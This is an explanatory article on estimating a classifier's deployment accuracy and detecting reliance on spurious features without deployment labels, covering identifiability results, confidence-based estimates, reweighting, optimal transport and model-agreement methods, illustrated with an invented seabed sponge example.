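# Detecting Reliance on Wrong Features When Nobody Can Label Deployment Data

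## The problem, and what unlabelled data cannot show

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species or card payments into honest and fraudulent ones. Most modern classifiers learn from examples. Developers collect inputs whose right answers they know, run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match, and test it on examples they held back. If it scores well, they usually deploy it.

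A good score can mislead, because a model can reach the right answer through a cue that only happens to accompany it. In an example from *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022), if most training photographs of otters contain water, a model may come to associate water with the answer "otter" and then do worse on otters on land. The study examined the five cues that mattered most to a trained image network for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Human annotators judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs of category and cue to be spurious, and these pairs involved 357 categories. Across those categories, all 89 models in the study were less accurate on photographs that lacked the cue.

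When a model relies on the wrong features, people who check its answers in use will notice a run of mistakes. The fault is hard to detect when nobody can check the answers.

### The terms, and a seabed to try them on

In an invented example, a survey team trains a classifier to label photographs of the seabed "sponge" or "no sponge". At the training sites, sponges grow on rock and the sand is bare, so the outline of a sponge and the presence of rock always occur together. The model relies on the rock. It is 90% accurate because it misjudges the ground in one photograph out of ten, for example when silt covers the rock. The team then photographs a new site that no diver can reach.

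A photograph's label is its correct answer, established by someone or something able to check it, perhaps a diver who has touched the object or a biologist who has put a piece of it under a microscope. The labelled photographs that the team held back for measurement are its reference data. The unlabelled photographs from the new site are deployment data. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

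A feature is a property of the input that could help predict the label. A stable feature keeps its relation to the label in deployment. A wrong feature, which much of the literature calls a shortcut or a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) defines this in terms of probabilities. The probability of seeing the feature depends on the label in the training data but not in the test data. Because this definition compares two datasets, the training data alone can't show which feature is wrong, and here the deployment data has no labels. Whether a feature is wrong also depends on which label is being predicted. Moayeri and colleagues found that part of their network responds to flowers, which are a sound basis for predicting "daisy" but a poor one for predicting "monarch butterfly".

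Which feature the model relies on matters only for inputs where the two features point to different answers. These mixed cases show either a sponge-like outline on sand or rock with no such outline. The sponge team has none in its training or reference data.

### Three questions that look like one

Discussions of monitoring easily confuse three questions: whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, and whether the model uses a wrong feature. The answer to any one of them can be yes while the answer to the other two is no.

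Only the question about inputs can be answered without labels. The team can test whether the new photographs differ statistically from the reference photographs. The test would detect greener water or a newer camera, though neither change necessarily lowers the model's accuracy. A shift is harmful only if it lowers accuracy, so an alarm that goes off for any shift will produce many false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) is one of the papers that build a detector around the distinction between harmful and harmless shifts.

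Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) made controlled changes to a public fraud-detection dataset of about 590,000 transactions and tested label-free monitors on it. The combined monitor caught every shift that affected the inputs, but it caught nothing when the rule linking transactions to fraud changed and the transactions did not. Better engineering would not have helped, because the monitor was receiving the same data as before. This is a concern in fraud detection because criminals have good reason to keep their transactions looking ordinary. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which random noise corrupts the deployment labels at a constant rate. A model that was perfect in training now makes errors, even though the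 inputs have not changed.

Whether the model uses a wrong feature is a fact about the model, and it can stay hidden behind excellent scores for as long as the cue and the label keep company. Murali and colleagues show how well hidden it can be. They built images in two halves. The bottom half showed a coat or a dress and carried the real task; the top half showed something unrelated that matched the label perfectly in training. When the top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to learn, the network scored 99.95% on held-back images of the same kind. With the top half blanked out it scored 50.75%, about what a coin would get. When the top half was instead an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to learn than coats and dresses, the network scored 99.12% on ordinary images and 98.95% with the top half blank. (Blanking half an image might itself confuse a network, but the second result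 makes that an unlikely explanation for the first.)

The sponge team therefore cannot use reference accuracy to distinguish a network that has learned the real task from one that ignores it. Finding rock in all the sponge photographs would only give them reason to suspect that the network relies on rock, because a model doesn't necessarily use every wrong feature present in the data.

### When nobody can supply the label

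Labels are often just expensive, and the right response is to pay for some. In other cases, money cannot buy them, either at all or in time.

One such case is a place that nobody can inspect, such as most of the deep seafloor. *How little we've seen* (Bell, Johannes and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 43,681 deep-sea dives to estimate that people have seen at most 0.001% of the deep seafloor since 1958. About 65% of the observations come from within 200 nautical miles of the United States, Japan or New Zealand, and a single canyon off California accounts for nearly half of all dives into canyons. A seabed classifier trained on these records would have reference data from a few well-visited spots and deployment data from everywhere else. Even with photographs from those other places, someone would still have to identify what they show.

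In other fields, labels do arrive, but too late. Solozobov notes that a bank learns which card payments were fraudulent only days or weeks afterwards, when customers complain, and that clinical outcomes can take months or years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates an alarm that fires when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, drops by more than 5%. The alarm fired soon after the model began to fail when labels were instant, but never fired when they were a month late, partly because the simulation covered only about 33 days. But the paper describes a one-year delay as the most realistic for mental-health outcomes, and a failing model can do a lot of harm in that time.

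On other tasks, people cannot judge an answer even when they can see it. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof-checking language Lean, more than half of the papers came without any Lean code, and three of those have since been retracted over a sign error. The label for a paper without Lean code is the verdict of an expert who has followed the argument, so a paper that no expert can follow has no label.

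People can sometimes label an answer correct even when they can't understand it. An example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that people find it almost unreadable and that a prose version would run to about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a guide for human readers, but its second draft still did not itself fully prove thirteen intermediate hypotheses. Yet within a day several independent checking programs had gone through the whole proof and accepted it, and the Lean and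 Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein also checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

So "nobody can label it" has to mean that neither a person nor a machine can check the answer. Even with a machine check, the computer establishes only that a formal statement follows from the axioms, and people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they meant. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and setting all three unknowns to zero solves the equation. Of 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's standard library, but nothing comparable exists for a photograph of the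 deep seabed.

### Two seabeds, one set of photographs

Suppose outline and rock agree in 60% of the photographs at the new site, and the other 40% are mixed cases. How accurate is the model there?

If the outline marks the sponge, as most people would guess, then the things standing on the sand are sponges and the flat rock is bare. On the 60% of photographs where the cues agree, the model is right 90% of the time, as before. On the mixed cases it relies on the rock and is wrong, except for the 10% where it misjudges the ground and is right by accident. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, or 58%.

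But suppose the shapes on the sand are heaps of sediment, and the flat rock carries a thin encrusting sponge with almost no outline. Then rock indicates sponge, the model has been relying on the stable feature all along, and it is right on 90% of the mixed cases too.

| Photographs at the new site | Share | Model accuracy if outline marks the sponge | Model accuracy if rock marks the sponge |
|---|---|---|---|
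| Outline and rock agree | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixed cases | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 58% | 90% |

The photographs are identical in both columns, and the same model gives the same answers with the same confidence. If the team trains ten more models and counts how often they agree, that count is also the same. Any label-free accuracy estimate, meaning an estimate of deployment accuracy that uses no deployment labels, is therefore the same on both seabeds. The true accuracies differ by 32 points, so the estimate is wrong by at least 16 points on at least one seabed. The safest estimate is 74%, which is wrong by 16 points on both. Choosing the estimate at random does not help, because the expected error is still at least 16 points on one seabed or the other.

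The reference data contain no mixed cases, so "outline means sponge" and "rock means sponge" fit every labelled photograph equally well. A million more unlabelled photographs from the new site would make the 40% estimate very precise but would not show which rule is correct. Replacing the model with one that detects the outline equally well would not help either, since that model would be 90% accurate on the first seabed and 58% on the second.

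The two seabeds are also the simple cases. If some of the shapes on the sand are sponges and others are sediment, in an unknown pattern, the model could be right on none of the mixed cases or on all of them, and its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. But if the two seabeds are the only possibilities, one label, obtained by taking a scoop from under one of those shapes, is enough to tell whether the accuracy is 58% or 90%.

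Assuming covariate shift does not solve the problem. A covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the right answer for each input stays the same. This assumption is among the most common in the field, and it holds on both seabeds, because a given photograph has the same right answer at the new site as it would have had at the old ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) includes a second condition in its definition, that every input which can occur in deployment can also occur in training. People who say they assume covariate shift usually state only the first condition, but the second matters more here. When both hold, one can estimate deployment accuracy by weighting each reference example by the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. The mixed cases violate the second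 condition. Their frequency is 40% in deployment and zero in training, so the ratio is undefined.

### The general results

Garg and colleagues prove a general result that covers the sponge example. Suppose the team knows everything it could ever learn without deployment labels, namely the full training distribution p_S(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, and the full distribution of deployment inputs p_T(x). Their Proposition 1 states that the team can then determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in deployment if and only if this knowledge, together with the team's assumptions, leaves only one possible p_T(y | x), the probability of each label given each input in deployment.

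If only one rule is possible, accuracy can be calculated. If two rules are possible, they differ on some inputs, and a classifier that matches one of them on those inputs will have a different accuracy under each rule. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new site. This is discouraging, because a team that could find the best classifier would simply deploy it.

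They conclude as a corollary that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. They illustrate this by contrasting covariate shift with label shift, in which the categories become more or less common but each category still looks the same. In an invented example, a medical test comes back positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, and half of the people in the reference data are ill. Then 60% of results are positive, and 75% of the people who test positive are ill. At a new clinic, 84% of results are positive. If illness has become more common (label shift), 90% of the patients there must be ill, and the test is right for 88% of them. If instead each result still means what it used to mean (covariate shift), the test is right for 77%. Both explanations fit the reference data and the 84% exactly.

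The team also cannot tell from the unlabelled data which account applies. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of a shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from such data. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels rather than a single label. They construct two labelling rules that cannot be told apart without deployment labels but require sets of different sizes. Any label-free method that is safe under both rules must return needlessly large sets under one of them, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

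These statements concern the worst case, so label-free estimates can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose one, average thresholded confidence, which did well on their benchmarks, though they say it must fail on some shifts. The theorem rules out an estimate that is reliable without any assumptions about the shift.

A similar problem arises earlier, when one tries to identify the wrong feature from labelled training data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using images of a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green. In the training data, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour matches 85% of the time. The images come in equal parts from two sources, but nobody has recorded which image came from which. Shape could be the stable feature, matching the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the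 other. Or colour could be the stable feature, matching 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the sources are pooled, both accounts produce identical data, in which shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, colour alone in 21.25%, shape alone in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. Theorem 1 in the paper extends this beyond digits, showing that if data contain a wrong feature, a different causal model with different stable features can generate the same data.

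They also tested this on two image datasets, one where shape was the stable feature and one where colour was. In the test images, the wrong feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the hidden sources of the data, scored 67% when shape was stable and 18% when colour was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80%, and a method that was given the true source of each image scored 66% and 85%. Anyone who had seen only the results for stable shape, which is the standard benchmark, would have concluded that EIIL could find stable features, when it was only biased towards the feature that happened to be stable there.

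That last result shows that extra information can help, but it would not help the sponge team. Outline and rock agree at every one of the team's training sites, so recording which site each photograph came from adds nothing. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) states the consequence for procedures that only observe: two causal models can share all their training data and still disagree on every group of mixed cases.

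An assumption helps by ruling out some of the labelling rules that are consistent with the data. A biologist who knows that no encrusting sponge lives at that depth can rule out the second seabed, which gives 58%. That knowledge comes from outside the photographs, and its reliability can be examined. A method that returns 88% for the same site has in effect ruled out the first seabed, whether or not anyone stated this. Every label-free method relies on some such assumption, and readers of its results should ask which labelling rules it excludes and on what evidence.

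## Estimating accuracy from confidence and by reweighting old data

The least demanding label-free accuracy estimates need only the deployed model and its reference data, and most of them start from the model's confidence. For each input, a typical classifier outputs a probability for every category. It answers with the most probable category, and the probability of that category is its confidence, written c(x) for an input x. A model that outputs 0.93 for "sponge" and 0.07 for "no sponge" answers "sponge" with a confidence of 0.93.

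### Three estimates from confidence

Average confidence takes these numbers at face value. Over n deployment inputs,

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ).

A model's average confidence on the deployment data matches its accuracy there if the model is calibrated on that data, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks are often overconfident. Developers can rescale the outputs until confidence matches accuracy on the reference data, but the correction may not carry over to new data. Garg and colleagues tested average confidence on re-collected and redrawn versions of ImageNet, and the estimates were off by 18 points on average before rescaling and by 6 points afterwards.

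Difference of confidences cancels out any overconfidence that stays constant. If A is the accuracy on the reference data, and C_ref and C_dep are the average confidences on reference and deployment data,

estimated accuracy = A − (C_ref − C_dep).

The assumption is that each point of lost confidence costs one point of accuracy.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses only the order of the confidences. One chooses a threshold t so that the share of reference examples below it equals the reference error, and then counts the deployment examples that are not below it:

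share of reference examples with c(x) < t = 1 − A

estimated accuracy = share of deployment examples with c(x) ≥ t.

The model can be right on some examples below the threshold and wrong on some above it. On the reference data, these two groups are equal in size, and the estimate is correct in deployment as long as they stay equal.

With rescaled outputs and a score that uses all the predicted probabilities instead of only the largest, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on the ImageNet variants, 2.7 on satellite images from later years and various regions, and 1.6 on product reviews by new reviewers. The error rose to between 7 and 18 points when the categories stayed the same but included new subtypes, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. On those tests, difference of confidences was off by 21 to 29 points.

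### Why the seabed estimate is 30 points too high

The sponge classifier is 90% accurate on its reference data, so the team sets the confidence threshold where 10% of the reference photographs fall below it. In most of these, silt hides the ground. The new site is slightly siltier, and 12% of its photographs fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 88%. If the outline marks the sponge, the true accuracy is 58%.

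The other two formulas do no better. Suppose average confidence is 93% on the reference data and 92% at the new site. The average-confidence formula estimates accuracy at the new site as 92%. The difference-of-confidences formula subtracts the drop in confidence from the 90% accuracy on the reference data, which gives 90 − (93 − 92) = 89%.

Confidence hardly falls because the rock is as clear as before. The model does not use the outline, so it treats a sponge on sand exactly like bare sand and predicts "no sponge" with high confidence. Murky water or a blurred lens would lower its confidence because they obscure the rock too. This helps explain why these methods do well on benchmarks made by adding blur and noise to ordinary photographs.

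Thresholded confidence can work even when a model uses a wrong feature. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which the classifier adds up the evidence from a stable feature and a wrong one, and the reference data include some mixed cases.

Suppose the outline contributes between 0 and 3 points towards the right answer, with every value equally likely. The ground adds 1 point when it agrees with the outline and subtracts 1 when it doesn't. The model is more confident the further the total is from zero. When the cues agree, the total lies between 1 and 4, and the model is always right. When they disagree, the total lies between −1 and 2, so the model is wrong in a third of these mixed cases. A third of the mixed cases, and none of the others, also fall within a threshold distance of 0.5 from zero. If mixed cases go from 10% of the inputs to 40%, the true error and the estimated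 error both rise from 3.3% to 13.3%.

The sponge team's model meets neither condition, because it gives the outline no weight and its reference data contain no mixed cases. Without mixed cases, no number of labelled reference examples is enough for the theorem's guarantee. Even a few mixed cases might not be enough, because the guarantee, at 95% probability, requires about 880 labelled examples if a tenth of them are mixed and about 88,000 if a hundredth are.

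The method can also be inaccurate when both conditions hold. Garg and colleagues show that it overestimates accuracy if the stable feature becomes fainter in deployment. In the invented example, if no outline contributes more than 1 point, the model is wrong on every mixed case, but only half of those cases fall below the threshold. If 40% of cases are mixed, the method estimates 80% accuracy when the true accuracy is 60%.

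Most of the paper's real datasets do not isolate a wrong feature. The closest is a collection of online comments, split by the demographic group each comment mentions, that a model must classify as toxic or not. A model may well have learned to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. On this dataset, thresholded confidence misestimated accuracy by about 7 points and average confidence by about 11.

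### Two ways to reuse old labels

The methods described so far use the reference labels only to set a baseline or a threshold. Importance weighting and optimal transport use those labels to score the model under the new conditions, but the two methods make opposite assumptions about what has changed.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, a change only in which inputs occur. It recalculates accuracy on the reference data with each example weighted by how much more common such inputs have become:

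estimated accuracy = average over reference examples of w(x) × (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

Optimal transport assumes that the underlying cases and their labels are the same as before and that only the recorded features have changed. It pairs deployment inputs with reference examples to minimize the total distance within pairs, then gives each deployment input the label of its paired example.

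The difference matters when a company predicts churn, meaning which subscribers will leave. In an invented example, a model predicts that inactive users will leave and active users will stay. In the reference data, 20% of users are inactive. Of these, 70% leave, against 10% of active users, so the model is 86% accurate. In a new batch, the records show 50% of users as inactive. If people really have become less active, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 80%. If instead a database fault has wiped the activity of 30% of users, who are still active, the model predicts that they will leave and is right about only 10% of them. Accuracy is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 62%. Because the records are identical in the two cases, importance weighting gives 80% both times and optimal transport gives 62%.

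Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, ran this comparison on data from a music streaming service. They simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling less active users. They also simulated a failure in the join that attaches activity data to each user's record, by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who do leave with the share of leavers the model identifies. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 random draws.

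| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate only under its own kind of shift, and under the other kind it is worse than assuming that nothing has changed. When both changes occur, assuming no change beats both methods. (That baseline's error is simply the size of the true change in the score, so the two changes probably cancelled out in part.)

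The failed join in this test unintentionally created a wrong feature. Recorded inactivity predicted leaving in the training data but no longer did so reliably in deployment. This is the case where importance weighting made things worse.

Leest and colleagues propose using the data pipeline's logs to identify which change occurred, for example from a flag that shows whether the join succeeded for each user. They reproduce the fault on the labelled reference data, then reweight using only the features that the fault did not affect. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments. The method depends on someone having recorded the fault, and on users with the same values for the unaffected features still behaving as they did before.

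Logs can't help the sponge team because nothing is broken. Importance weights are undefined for the mixed cases, so people commonly weight by a summary such as confidence instead. Suppose the model is right on half of the low-confidence reference photographs and on 94.4% of the rest. If the low-confidence share rises from 10% to 12%, reweighting gives an estimated accuracy of 89%, which only repeats the confidence estimate in another form.

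The estimate from optimal transport depends on how one measures the distance between photographs. If photographs with similar outlines count as close, a sponge on sand gets the label of a sponge on rock, and the estimated accuracy is 58%. If photographs with similar ground count as close, it gets the label of bare sand, and the estimate is about 90%. Choosing the distance therefore means assuming which seabed the photographs show.

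### Looking at the spread of answers

A failing model may give the same few answers to every input with full confidence. Average confidence misses this because it treats each input separately. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread across the categories.

Their best measure uses a table of the model's probabilities, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k categories. It takes the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values (numbers that describe how much the table varies along independent directions). The score is this norm divided by √(min(n, k) × n), so it cannot exceed 1. With ten categories and many inputs, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and uses all categories equally often. It is 0.32 if the model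 is certain that every input belongs to the same category, and 0.10 if it gives all categories equal probability for every input.

To convert the score into an accuracy estimate, a team has to fit a line to datasets where it knows both the score and the true accuracy, such as blurred and darkened copies of its reference photographs. Across four groups of image tests, such a line accounted for 98% of the variation in true accuracy, compared with 89% for thresholded confidence and 86% for average confidence.

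None of these tests isolated a known wrong feature, but two came close to doing so. One used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints. Thresholded confidence and difference of confidences deviated from the fitted line on ObjectNet, while the nuclear norm stayed close to it. The other used Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. A model may have learned the look of a particular hospital's slides. Deng and colleagues used each score to rank 45 models by their accuracy on Camelyon17. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, thresholded confidence reached 0.11 and the nuclear norm 0.77.

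Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the spread of answers more directly in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They assume that each category is about as common in deployment as in training. Suppose half of a radar detector's training echoes came from ships, but in rougher seas it reports a ship in only 20% of echoes, with 95% confidence in every answer. If half the echoes still come from ships, at least 30% of its answers must be wrong, however confident it is.

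Their estimator pairs the model's outputs with a set of labels in the training proportions. A pair's mismatch is one minus the probability that the output assigns to its label, and the estimator chooses the pairing with the lowest total mismatch. This is optimal transport again, applied to the model's outputs rather than its inputs. In the example, 70% of the outputs are paired with the label they predict, with a mismatch of 0.05 each, and the other 30% are paired with the opposite label, with a mismatch of 0.95 each. The estimated error is the average mismatch, 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 32%, whereas average confidence would give 5%. A second version counts the mismatches above a threshold instead of averaging them.

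Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one recording from a coastal radar in China, and tested each on 70 other recordings from the same three days. They averaged the errors in estimated accuracy, giving the rare recordings on which a detector did badly as much weight as the common ones on which it did well. For detecting targets against clutter, average confidence was off by 32 points, thresholded confidence by 27, and the two new estimators by 3.8 and 2.2. The confidence methods were worst on the recordings where the detectors failed most, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

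The shift in these recordings was in the clutter (echoes from waves), and the study did not test for reliance on a wrong feature. Assuming fixed proportions is reasonable for one radar over three days, but it would be risky for a seabed that nobody has visited. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm also became less reliable when the rarest category was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one.

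Even with the right proportions, the spread of answers can fail to reveal the sponge team's problem. Suppose half of the mixed cases are sponges on sand and half are bare rock. The model misses about as many sponges as it falsely detects, so its total sponge count is correct. The radar estimator then gives the same result as average confidence.

### Learning the estimator from other models

One can also train a second model to predict accuracy instead of choosing a formula. Pham, Huynh and colleagues do this with a small neural network in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026). Its inputs are three measures of how far the evaluated model's internal representation of the new data lies from that of its training data, plus 512 numbers that characterise that model. They train the network on a pool of reference models and 30,000 shifted datasets for which they know the true accuracy. For a new model, they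 adjust only the 512 numbers in a few steps, using labelled examples of shift.

The average error was 3.8 points on image models outside the training pool, compared with 17.5 for thresholded confidence. It was 3.7 points on models that turn questions into database queries and 4.7 points on large language models, including GPT-5.1, when only their text output was available. Garg and colleagues report errors below 5 points for thresholded confidence on most of their tests, compared with 17.5 here, so performance on one collection of shifts is a poor guide to performance on another.

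That also applies to the learned estimator. Its error rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points when the training pool covered less than a quarter of the model designs in the test, and to 6.8 when the collection of shifts shrank to a quarter of its original size or less.

One of the image shifts, moving objects to new backgrounds, is relevant here. An image generator made this change, or altered the lighting or materials, while the label stayed the same. But Pham and colleagues do not report results for moved backgrounds separately or check whether the models relied on the background. Keeping the label also assumes that the correct label does not depend on the background. Someone who pastes a sponge's outline onto sand and labels the result "sponge" assumes that such shapes on a sandy seabed are never heaps of sediment.

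### When to use these estimates

Confidence-based estimates suit shifts that make the model's own cue harder to detect, such as blur, noise, poor light or a worse sensor. They are also reasonable when the reference data contain plenty of mixed cases and the model is less confident on them, which the team can check before deployment because the reference data have labels. Importance weighting suits a known change in the mix of familiar inputs, and optimal transport suits a known fault in how the data were recorded. For the sponge team, a drop in estimated accuracy would be a good reason to investigate, but an estimate that stayed at 88% would not show that the model was still accurate.

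Some failures of these assumptions can be detected without labels. If the share of each answer the model gives changes a lot while its confidence stays high, either the true proportions have changed or many answers are wrong, and someone who knows the site may be able to tell which. If importance weighting and optimal transport give very different results, the estimate depends on the kind of shift that occurred, and the team has to find that out from logs or from people before using either result.

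Very large importance weights are another warning sign, because a few reference examples then represent a large part of the deployment data. Capping the weights, as Leest and colleagues do at 5, makes the estimate less variable but does not supply the missing examples. A related test is to train a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from deployment inputs. If it can almost always distinguish some group of deployment inputs from the reference inputs, the reference data contain nothing comparable, and reweighting cannot estimate accuracy on that group.

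This last test could expose the problem at the sponge site, since 40% of the new photographs show a combination that never occurred before. Greener water would also set it off, so the team should look at the photographs the classifier separates most easily and work out what is new about them. A biologist who finds sponge-like shapes on sand would have good reason to distrust the 88%, even without knowing what the shapes are.

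## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Confidence fails on the seabed because it comes from the same network whose answers are in doubt. Another check is to compare that network's answers with a second network's. The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. Measuring it requires no labels, and wherever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

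Turning an agreement rate into an accuracy is harder, because networks can make the same errors. If two networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs, they disagree on no inputs when their errors are identical and on 20% when their errors never overlap. Every accuracy estimate based on agreement therefore assumes something about how much the errors overlap.

### Two training runs of the same network

On ordinary test data, the rate at which two networks disagree can be close to their average error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network repeatedly on the same 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the random starting weights. The networks erred on 33.7% of new images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. Their mistakes therefore differed considerably,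 even though their training data was identical. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar match in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets.

Jiang and colleagues call this match the generalisation disagreement equality, and they prove that it holds on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is calibrated. The ensemble's probability for a category is the share of runs that choose it. Suppose that 80% of the networks answer "sponge" for every photograph in some group, and that 80% of those photographs do show sponges. Two networks picked at random disagree when one answers "sponge" and the other doesn't, which happens with probability

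0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

A single network errs on 20% of the photographs with sponges and on 80% of those without, so its error is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. With two categories, error and disagreement both equal 2q(1 − q) for any share q. If the ensemble is calibrated at every q, they are also equal over the whole dataset. If it isn't, they differ by at most the calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the calibration error was 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.0.

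The method requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the deployment data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular because checking calibration requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement equals the error predicted from the ensemble's own probabilities, so the method again relies on average confidence, now from many networks instead of one.

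Calibration on reference data may not carry over to deployment data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, and was worse still on a dataset that adds images from another source. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when a team would most want to rely on it. Even so, error in their tests rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relation holds better than the theory can explain.

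The match also held under some real shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

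Learning a wrong feature undermines the calibration condition, because the model is confident and wrong on inputs where that feature conflicts with the stable one. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a toy classifier. If every training run learns the same wrong feature, the ensemble is also unanimous on those inputs.

### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the assumption that disagreement equals error with a weaker one, that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between reference and deployment data.

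Estimating accuracy from agreement starts from accuracy-on-the-line, a pattern that Miller and colleagues described in 2021. Plotting many models' accuracy on shifted data against their reference accuracy often gives points close to a straight line. The fit is better after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. This transform converts a percentage to the position on a standard bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so a one-percentage-point change counts for more near the ends of the scale than in the middle.

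For a network h, accuracy-on-the-line means that

Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy of h) = a × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy of h) + b.

Nobody can find the slope a and the intercept b this way without deployment labels. But Baek and colleagues observed that, where this relation holds, pairs of networks h and h′ follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept:

Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement of h and h′) = a × Φ⁻¹(reference agreement of h and h′) + b.

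Everything in this second equation is measurable without deployment labels. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Collect several networks for the task and measure each one's accuracy on the reference data.
2. For every pair, measure the agreement rate on the reference data and on the deployment data.
3. Apply the probit transform to these rates and fit a straight line, which gives a and b.
4. Put the transformed reference accuracy of the deployed network into the line and convert the result back into a percentage.

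Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of the reference inputs agree on 78% of the deployment inputs, and pairs that agree on 80% of the reference inputs agree on 63% of the deployment inputs. After applying Φ⁻¹ to these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. For a network with 90% reference accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, so the estimated deployment accuracy is Φ(0.78), or about 78%.

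A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement rates of the particular network. For each pair it sets

average of the two Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) + a × [average of the two Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(reference agreement)].

Three or more networks give enough of these equations to solve for every network's deployment accuracy. If a pair agrees less in deployment than the line predicts, the estimates for that pair fall.

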